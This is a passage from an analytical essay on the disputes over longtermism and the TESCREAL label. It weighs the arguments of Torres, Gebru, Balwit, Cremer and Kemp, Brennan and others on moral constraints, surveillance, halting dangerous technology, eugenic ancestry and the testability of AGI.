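This protects people only from tyranny that lasts forever. A surveillance state that collapsed after fifty years would be an ordinary harm and would count for almost nothing compared with *N*. Bostrom's remark in 2002 that a Nazi-style state lasting a decade would be "endurable" follows the same logic. The calculation also requires somebody to decide which regimes count as dystopias, and a government that had just saved several cities with freedom tags, and whose citizens were grateful, would probably not count itself as one. Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then spend a long period, the "Long Reflection", deciding what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp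 object that people cannot steer away from dystopias in the meantime unless they have already decided what makes a future dystopian.

### Would moral constraints hold?

Balwit's reply to the magazine essays is the most detailed, and much of it concerns Torres's use of quotations. Torres quoted Bostrom as making the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". Balwit pointed out that Bostrom's sentence begins "For standard utilitarians". Without those words, he appears to be telling everyone what to do rather than saying what follows from a particular moral theory. She made a similar complaint about how Torres quoted Bostrom's description of a recoverable catastrophe as a "small misstep for mankind". Torres left out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests that people should perhaps regard both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as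 unimaginably bad.

Torres answered by reproducing Balwit's essay with comments inserted. Torres did not dispute that words were missing, but said that they were criticising the view Bostrom set out, whether or not he held it, and that total utilitarianism was in any case central to that view. Torres thought the phrase "unimaginably bad" mattered very little in Bostrom's thinking, whereas existential risk and Maxipok mattered a great deal. Torres also objected that Balwit was defending her own boss, which is a reason to check her quotations but does not make them wrong.

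Balwit is right about the first quotation. Readers would naturally take the shortened sentence as Bostrom's own instruction, even though a writer may criticise a view without attributing it to anyone. Some of the criticism still applies to Bostrom when the qualifier is restored, because he proposed Maxipok in his own voice, though only as a rule of thumb, and Torres could have made the point honestly by quoting that passage.

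Balwit also argued that longtermists are unlikely to take harm lightly, since they tend to donate to charity, avoid eating animals and work to prevent wars and pandemics. Their organisations publish warnings against doing harm for good ends. Several philosophers in the field, including Bostrom, have written about the danger of letting tiny probabilities of vast benefits dictate decisions, a problem known as fanaticism. Many longtermists also give weight to several moral theories because they are unsure which is correct. Even so, she called it an open question whether longtermism is more prone to justifying atrocities than other ideologies.

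Cremer and Kemp give reasons to doubt two of these safeguards. Longtermists have written papers on fanaticism, but Cremer and Kemp know of no practical and consistent solution to it. The proposed methods for acting under moral uncertainty tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh its rivals when the future population is assumed to be very large, so someone with only modest confidence in total utilitarianism could still end up doing much of what it recommends.

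Torres ended the rejoinder about halfway through Balwit's essay, before reaching her discussion of limits on harm. Balwit had cut a section on surveillance and preemptive war to save space. But Torres did include a thought experiment relevant to limits on harm. Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people a thousand years from now. Suzy invents a technology that will prevent a million happy people from being born then. Total utilitarians who count only the wellbeing lost should regard the two as equally bad, so if they would torture Joey to stop him, they should be willing to torture Suzy too. Torres says that many moral theories would permit torturing Joey under unrealistically ideal conditions, but finds torturing Suzy completely unacceptable.

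A longtermist who thinks torture is always wrong can refuse in both cases, and one who thinks killing people is worse than failing to create them can treat the cases differently. The trouble is with a common position in between, on which moral constraints hold until enough is at stake. If the lives of people who might never exist count towards "enough", existential risk will exceed almost any limit. Belfield's answer to the arithmetic of tiny risks makes this worse. He argued that good policies might reduce existential risk by somewhere between 1 and 10 per cent, so longtermists need not rely on minuscule probabilities. But with the hundred trillion future people that Greaves and MacAskill suppose, a reduction of one percentage point is worth

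10¹⁴ × 10⁻² = 10¹² lives,

or more than a hundred times the number of people now alive. Longtermists who want moral constraints to survive numbers like these must say either that the constraints never give way, or that merely possible lives cannot override them. Appeals to the good character of present longtermists do not settle which.

Peter Singer, whose work helped to inspire effective altruism, partly agrees with Torres. In a passage that Torres quotes, he warns that longtermism can make present problems seem almost insignificant while "providing a rationale for doing almost anything" to help humanity survive and spread beyond Earth. He does not claim that this rationale would be sound. As a utilitarian, he cannot object that good consequences never justify harm.

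According to Balwit, Häggström resented Torres's use of his example of a nuclear attack on Germany, because it made him look like an opponent of longtermism when he supports it. But Torres had told *Aeon*'s readers that Häggström generally speaks well of longtermism, while calling this perplexing. Balwit thought the example showed that longtermists could notice and discuss the dangers of their own ideas.

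Cremer's experience suggests that such discussion was not always welcome. In *Democratising Risk*, she reports that the published version was the paper's twenty-eighth, that more than twenty people had reviewed it, and that some of them tried to stop its publication, mainly because they feared offending funders. She did not know whether the fear was justified. MacAskill replied that he was sorry and would be excited to fund serious criticism of longtermism. A commenter speaking for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of the movement, said that whoever had issued such warnings did not speak for it. These replies are to the funders' credit, but researchers who expect punishment may keep quiet even if no one intends to punish them.

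Constraints that longtermists accept would do little to restrain a politician who merely borrowed their arguments. Balwit replied that an autocrat could misuse any ideology in this way. Cremer and Kemp think the fear of extinction is an unusually good excuse, because larger threats make more extreme emergency powers easier to justify. They point out that the United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the danger of sudden nuclear war helped to give its president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died under governments with more emergency powers, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster. None of these governments needed longtermism to justify its powers, which supports Balwit's point, but the examples show how readily a frightening threat can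 loosen the usual limits on power.

### Could anyone enforce a halt without intrusive monitoring?

Torres would rather stop dangerous inventions than watch everyone who might misuse them. Bostrom and van der Merwe dismiss a complete halt as "hardly realistic". Balwit thought that many longtermists would slow technology down if they could, but that they would lose the chance to make it safer if they campaigned for a halt.

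Cremer and Kemp offer a fuller defence of halting than Torres does. They say the field dismisses bans and moratoriums without good evidence, and they cite one that seems to have worked. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 international convention prohibited the hostile use of such techniques, and research appears to have declined. They also see no reason why humanity could not develop defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes while refusing to develop more dangerous things.

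Weather modification is an easy case, however. It takes a large programme to change a monsoon, and only a few governments would have a reason to try. A ban on a technology that many people could develop is much harder to keep. In a footnote, Bostrom observes that if many actors each have some independent chance of doing something, the chance that at least one of them will do it approaches certainty as their number grows. If *n* laboratories each have a probability *p* of breaking a ban, the probability that at least one does so is

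1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each laboratory had a 1 per cent chance of committing a violation, the chance of at least one violation would be 63 per cent with a hundred laboratories and more than 99 per cent with five hundred. Inspections could lower each laboratory's risk, but someone would have to carry them out.

How intrusive inspections would be depends on what the technology requires. To abolish nuclear weapons, Bostrom would set up inspections with "whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary" to ensure that nobody rebuilt them. Governments might find that hard to accept, but inspectors would be looking for reactors and enrichment plants, not watching people at home. Yudkowsky's proposal to track advanced chips works the same way. If the bomb had required only glass, metal and a battery, inspectors would have had nothing distinctive to look for.

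Torres could therefore answer that a halt that began early enough would require governments to watch thousands of laboratories, whereas the panopticon must watch billions of people. In 2019 Torres worried that new technologies weaken law enforcement, which is a reason to act before those technologies spread. But the monitoring would have to last as long as the halt, and it could not make anyone forget a dangerous method that was already public.

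Another question is whether longtermists could accept a permanent halt. Belfield said that humanity might decide, after a Long Reflection, never to leave Earth or become posthuman, and that longtermists need not regard this as a disaster. Ord is less open to halting technology in general. Cremer and Kemp quote him listing a world that chooses to "completely renounce further technological progress" among the dystopias that people might wrongly come to desire.

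In the rejoinder to Balwit, Torres describes a much happier version of that world. People decide not to build any more extremely dangerous technology and live in small green communities, where everyone is friendly, owns a kitten and watches the sunset. Torres complains that longtermists would have to call this an existential catastrophe. But everyone in the story has agreed to stop building such technology, and Torres does not say what the communities would do about a laboratory that had not agreed.

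## The TESCREAL label: the case for it and the objections

Since 2023, Torres has aimed much of this criticism at a wider target than longtermism. TESCREAL, the acronym that Torres coined with Gebru, who studies algorithmic bias, covers seven ideologies that the two of them treat as one connected bundle. The letters follow roughly the order in which the ideologies appeared:

- Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to enhance human bodies and minds radically, and perhaps to become posthuman.
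- Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, a libertarian one that hoped for limitless growth in intelligence, order and lifespan.
- Singularitarianism is the belief that self-improving AI will surpass human intelligence and change the world faster than people can understand.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, is the hope that posthumans and sentient machines will spread through the universe and re-engineer it.
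- Rationalism is the outlook of a community that grew up around Yudkowsky's blog LessWrong and tries to improve how people reason and make decisions.
- Effective altruism is the movement from which organised longtermism grew.
- Longtermism gives moral priority to improving the far future.

The boundaries between the movements grouped under the label are loose. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ozy Brennan treats cosmism as a near-synonym for extropianism. Rationalists and effective altruists share a way of reaching conclusions more than a picture of the future, and someone could join either community and decide that buying malaria nets is the best thing to do.

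In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 public conversation between Gebru and Torres, Torres explains that the acronym began as shorthand. They were writing a paper about influential figures in AI and kept having to list each person's affiliations. Bostrom, for example, had most of them. He was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expected a singularity, was close to the leading cosmist Ben Goertzel, and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top, because longtermism joins the other themes into one account of what the future ought to be.

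Torres also wanted a word for people who would never call themselves longtermists. In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius (2023) asked Torres how many people in Silicon Valley's boardrooms really believed in trillions of future people. Torres conceded that many would not use even the word "transhumanism", but suspected that these people would support merging human brains with AI and colonising space. The term "TESCREALism" lets Torres criticise that vision without having to show that a particular billionaire accepts a theory about the value of future lives.

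### The 2024 paper

In *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in *First Monday* in April 2024, Gebru and Torres ask which ideologies are driving the race to build AGI. They drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism, according to Jaiswal (2025) in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

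Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and tried to change populations over many generations. Its supporters encouraged people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children, and tried to stop people they considered unfit from having any. The second emerged late in the twentieth century, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to alter people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. According to Globaia, which has published a popular guide to the paper, the biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

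Gebru and Torres argue that the prejudices of the first wave survived along with its ideas. They cite messages from 1996 on the extropians' mailing list in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. They also cite approving references to Charles Murray, whose work on race and IQ they regard as scientific racism. Their third example is Carla Zoe Cremer's account of a score called "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", which the Centre for Effective Altruism tested for rating people. A candidate with an IQ of 100 would lose points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn any.

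Another of their examples is weaker. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people are having more children, but he raised it largely to dismiss it. He noted that IQ scores had been rising, and that natural selection works too slowly to matter before other developments overtake it.

The paper's other evidence concerns people and money. Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, co-wrote the first book on the subject and said he wanted to create "transhuman AGI". Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, whom Gebru places in the bundle, were early funders of the AI company DeepMind. Torres told Sirius that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had received $100,000 from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded. Gebru says the AI company Anthropic raised hundreds of millions of dollars from supporters of these ideologies,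 most of it from Sam Bankman-Fried.

These connections help explain why a few people set out to build AGI when most of their colleagues thought the idea absurd. Gebru recalls AI researchers at the time laughing at Musk's warnings about summoning the devil. The connections explain less about why large companies later spent so much on AI. Torres acknowledges that Microsoft and Google expect to make billions, and treats both profit and ideology as causes of the race. The paper also accepts that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views. These concessions leave open how much slower the race would have been without the ideology.

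### Can anyone test a system that is supposed to do everything?

Gebru and Torres begin their argument about safety with the vagueness of AGI as a goal. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* illustrates this vagueness by giving competing definitions, including the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company that builds software to detect tumours in X-rays can specify in advance which images the software will receive and how many errors are acceptable, and then test it. Nobody can write such a specification for a system that is supposed to perform any task. Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can design proper tests to determine what people should and should not use such systems for, and they call them "unscoped and thus unsafe".

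Gebru and Torres add that the pursuit of AGI already harms people. Developers train models on datasets too large for them to document or understand, and use enormous amounts of energy. Describing a system as if it were a person helps its makers avoid responsibility for what it does. Talk of existential risk lets the same companies present themselves as humanity's protectors. They recommend that researchers instead build "well-defined, well-scoped systems that prioritize people’s safety".

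The argument succeeds against any company that claims to have shown that a general-purpose system is safe for every use. Testing such a system can still be useful, because a tester can check whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen without listing everything else the model might do. A narrow purpose does not guarantee safety either, since the bomb in Bostrom's easy-nukes example has an extremely well-defined purpose.

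The testing argument also does not depend on the history of eugenics. An engineer who had never heard of Galton could accept it, and someone who rejected it could still find the evidence of racism on the mailing list damning.

### From too much policing to too little accountability

Mass surveillance is not part of the paper's central argument. It appears in neither Jaiswal's section-by-section summary nor Globaia's notes on the paper. The closest passage in the notes is Bostrom's line about a "small misstep for mankind", which Torres and Avital Balwit had already argued over.

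In *Aeon* in 2021, Torres feared that governments might use the threat of extinction to justify too much control over people. In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres's main worry about the language of safety was almost the reverse. They argued that companies use the same threat to escape control. Both could happen, but evidence that companies avoid responsibility for exploited workers does not show that anyone will build a panopticon.

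Torres still makes the earlier argument that a utopian vision becomes dangerous when people combine it with utilitarian reasoning. In the conversation with Gebru, Torres named the violent history of utopian movements as one of three reasons for leaving longtermism. The other two were discovering scholars outside the white, male tradition Torres had been reading and finding longtermism's philosophical foundations weaker than expected.

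The argument depends on both the vision and the reasoning. Gebru suggested that the whole bundle involves some form of utilitarian maximising, but Torres said that a person could be a transhumanist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. Torres therefore accuses more people of a dangerous way of thinking by extending the critique from longtermism to TESCREAL, but has less reason to assume that any one of them thinks that way.

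### Yudkowsky, Andreessen and the charge of lumping people together

Brennan grants that the label can be useful. Outsiders may need a name for assumptions that insiders no longer notice. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks AI will be the most beneficial invention in history and that people who delay it will be responsible for the deaths it could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's intelligent descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would seem to a medieval peasant to agree about nearly everything important, such as choosing leaders by vote.

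Brennan objects that Torres then treats everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman. Many people who work on AI have never heard of the seven ideologies.

Torres answered this in a later FAQ, denying ever claiming that everyone who identifies with one of the ideologies in the acronym is a TESCREAList. Torres does not count effective altruists who work only on poverty or animal welfare. This is a sensible correction, but it means that a reader can't tell whether a particular effective altruist belongs without knowing what that person thinks about AGI and the far future.

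Gebru and Torres maintain that the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Andreessen is less important than it looks. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page about the paper from Gebru's research institute, quotes Torres's comparison of effective altruists with effective accelerationists, who want to speed AI up: "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical". Gebru describes utopia and apocalypse as two sides of the same coin, with Musk as her main example. In her account, he raised the alarm when Google bought DeepMind and then helped to found OpenAI, and in 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause before announcing his own AI company. She thinks he has been consistent, because he predicts disaster whenever somebody else controls the technology.

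That is a plausible reading of Musk, but it doesn't fit Yudkowsky, who has asked governments to stop everyone. Two people can want the same distant future and disagree completely about what a government should do next year. For a critique of security measures, that disagreement matters more than the shared goal.

In 2023 James Hughes, a democratic socialist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh likened the TESCREAL framing to a conspiracy theory. They objected that it combines philosophies that contradict one another and neglects the left-wing tradition of thinking about technology. Torres acknowledged the variety in the interview with Sirius that October, but said that Hughes's influence was minor compared with Bostrom's. Torres explained that the label is meant to capture the techno-utopian vision that came out of these movements and "to gesture at the worst aspects of that".

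If Torres uses the label to pick out the worst and most influential parts of several movements, those parts will naturally look bad. Critics may reasonably concentrate on the most powerful people, but they cannot then treat them as a fair sample of transhumanists.

The comparison with a conspiracy theory is still too harsh for most of the case. Gebru and Torres rely on published books, known donations and public conferences, and their argument does not require a secret plan. Torres comes closer to a conspiracy theory in the same interview, suggesting that longtermists do their best to avoid mentioning their actual goals in public because the ideas would be bad publicity. But Ord and MacAskill set out their hopes for the long-term future in books for general readers. Gebru also counts both Musk's warnings and his investments as evidence for the same theory, which makes it hard to say what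 he could have done that would count against it.

### Strange thought experiments and ordinary behaviour

Brennan also disputes that what these people discuss shows what they will do. Torres has criticised Yudkowsky for arguing that it would be better to torture one person for fifty years than to let an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophers have always used repugnant cases to find out where principles and intuitions conflict, and that studies of ethics professors suggest the professors mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom.

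Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of the strange conclusions their arguments lead to, and Brennan admits that this is the source of the danger. They call refusing to follow an argument any further "getting off the crazy train". One reason to get off is that human reasoning is fallible, so anyone who concludes that a genocide is justified is much more likely to have made a mistake than to be right. Brennan concedes that it is hard to find a principled place to stop, and that people become uncomfortable when someone asks how they chose their stopping point.

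The fallibility argument is a good reason to distrust a calculation that recommends mass killing. It offers less protection against surveillance, which can expand in steps that each look moderate. A minister who would refuse to bomb a city might still approve a series of surveillance databases. Societies could drift into universal monitoring, as Bostrom thought they might, without anyone having to act on a conclusion they found repugnant.

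Brennan says that Torres has found members doing little beyond what every social movement does, such as raising money and talking to governments. On Yudkowsky's proposed treaty, Brennan argues that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that Torres's own preferred moratorium on AI research would also need some threat of force behind it. Brennan also points out that effective altruists condemned Bankman-Fried's enormous fraud. Their condemnation shows that the movement did not approve of the fraud, but it leaves open whether the movement's ideas made him more willing to take the risk.

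Brennan thinks Torres and the longtermists disagree only about what utopia should look like. Torres has urged people to give up trying to control nature, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who depend on machines. Torres does care about future generations, and objects to the supposed duty to colonise space and fill it with people, but that does not settle which technologies a more modest society would keep.

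### Does the eugenic ancestry matter?

An idea's origin does not settle whether it is true or harmful. Huxley's presidency of the Eugenics Society is a reason to look closely at transhumanism, but wanting everybody to live longer does not mean endorsing forced sterilisation. Transhumanists also say they have replaced coercion with choice, so that individuals decide on their own enhancements and the state has no say in who may have children.

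Gebru and Torres base their case on present attitudes as well as ancestry. They say that the old attitudes are still widespread, a claim that evidence can support or undermine. Torres also doubts that the new eugenics would remain voluntary, arguing in the conversation with Gebru that a "liberal" programme would restrict freedom in practice. When Sirius asked about altering embryos to prevent horrific diseases, Torres said that it could be permissible in some circumstances, but worried that treatment would lead to enhancement.

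The evidence is stronger for some letters of the acronym than for others. The extropians' messages are direct evidence about extropians. The link to effective altruism relies partly on Peter Singer, who defended allowing parents to end the lives of some severely disabled newborns. Many disabled people find that view abhorrent, but Singer based it on the welfare of the child and the family, not on improving the gene pool. The scoring system is better evidence because it came from one of the movement's central organisations and explicitly rewarded a high IQ, but trialling it does not show what most members believe.

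### What the label predicts about surveillance

Knowing that someone is a TESCREAList is very little help in predicting whether they would support Bostrom's freedom tags. Extropians held that free individuals and free markets, not governments, should steer the future, which rules out a worldwide police system. Yet Globaia lists Bostrom as an active Extropian in the 1990s, so even a single letter of the acronym covers both a doctrine opposed to the panopticon and the philosopher who imagined it.

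The rest of the bundle is just as divided. Andreessen opposes delay, Yudkowsky would enforce a halt with airstrikes, and Belfield, who defended longtermism, argued against monitoring everybody. Torres told Sirius about a document in which Bankman-Fried's brother and a colleague discussed buying the island nation of Nauru so that effective altruists could survive an event that killed up to 99.9 per cent of humanity. The idea is ugly, but it was a plan for a private refuge, not for mass surveillance.

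More useful than the TESCREAL label would be knowing whether someone thinks a cheap weapon of mass destruction is likely, whether they trust governments, and whether they accept limits on what may be done to people. Longtermism at least affects how much weight a person gives to a small risk of extinction, but knowing that they also hope to upload their mind to a computer adds almost nothing.

Torres could fairly reply that the label is meant to explain why people are trying to build AGI and doesn't have to predict views on policing. But then the argument about security still has to rest on what particular people have written, as it did in 2021.

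### How others have used the term

Journalists took up the word quickly. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) lists the *Financial Times*, *Business Insider* and *VentureBeat* among the publications that had used or investigated it, and notes that Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. Hardly anyone else has applied the label to themselves. The right-wing writer Richard Hanania accepted that Torres had identified something real but preferred "tech right", and the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff calls a similar outlook "the mindset". Those names at least identify the subject as a culture of wealthy technologists, without implying that donors to a poverty charity belong to it.

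Scholars have since used the 2024 paper for different purposes. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites it in arguing against making AGI the field's guiding aim, a position close to Gebru and Torres's own recommendation. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses their account to examine anti-Blackness in AI safety. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter's work on who counts as "Man", it argues that the utopia offered to all humanity does not really include Black and other marginalised people. This makes Gebru and Torres's claim about inherited prejudice more specific, and moves the discussion further from what governments might do in an emergency and towards whose safety researchers have in mind.

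*Whose Safety?* also says that most of the bundle's proponents share the fantasy of creating a superintelligence, and that the threat of apocalypse spurs them to build it first. That describes some founders of AI companies well, but not Yudkowsky.

*TESCREAL*, a reference entry Torres wrote after the 2024 paper, has the same difficulty. Torres now describes a TESCREAL "movement" that began in the early 1990s, has roots in nineteenth-century Russian cosmism as well as in eugenics, and has been enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015. The entry presents the framework as a way to study the root causes of the AGI race, whereas other critics study its effects. According to the entry, the movement holds that humanity must build AGI "as quickly as possible" while making sure that its builders can control it. Yudkowsky, who supplied Torres with the most alarming evidence for the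 security critique, rejects one of the movement's central aims as Torres describes them here.
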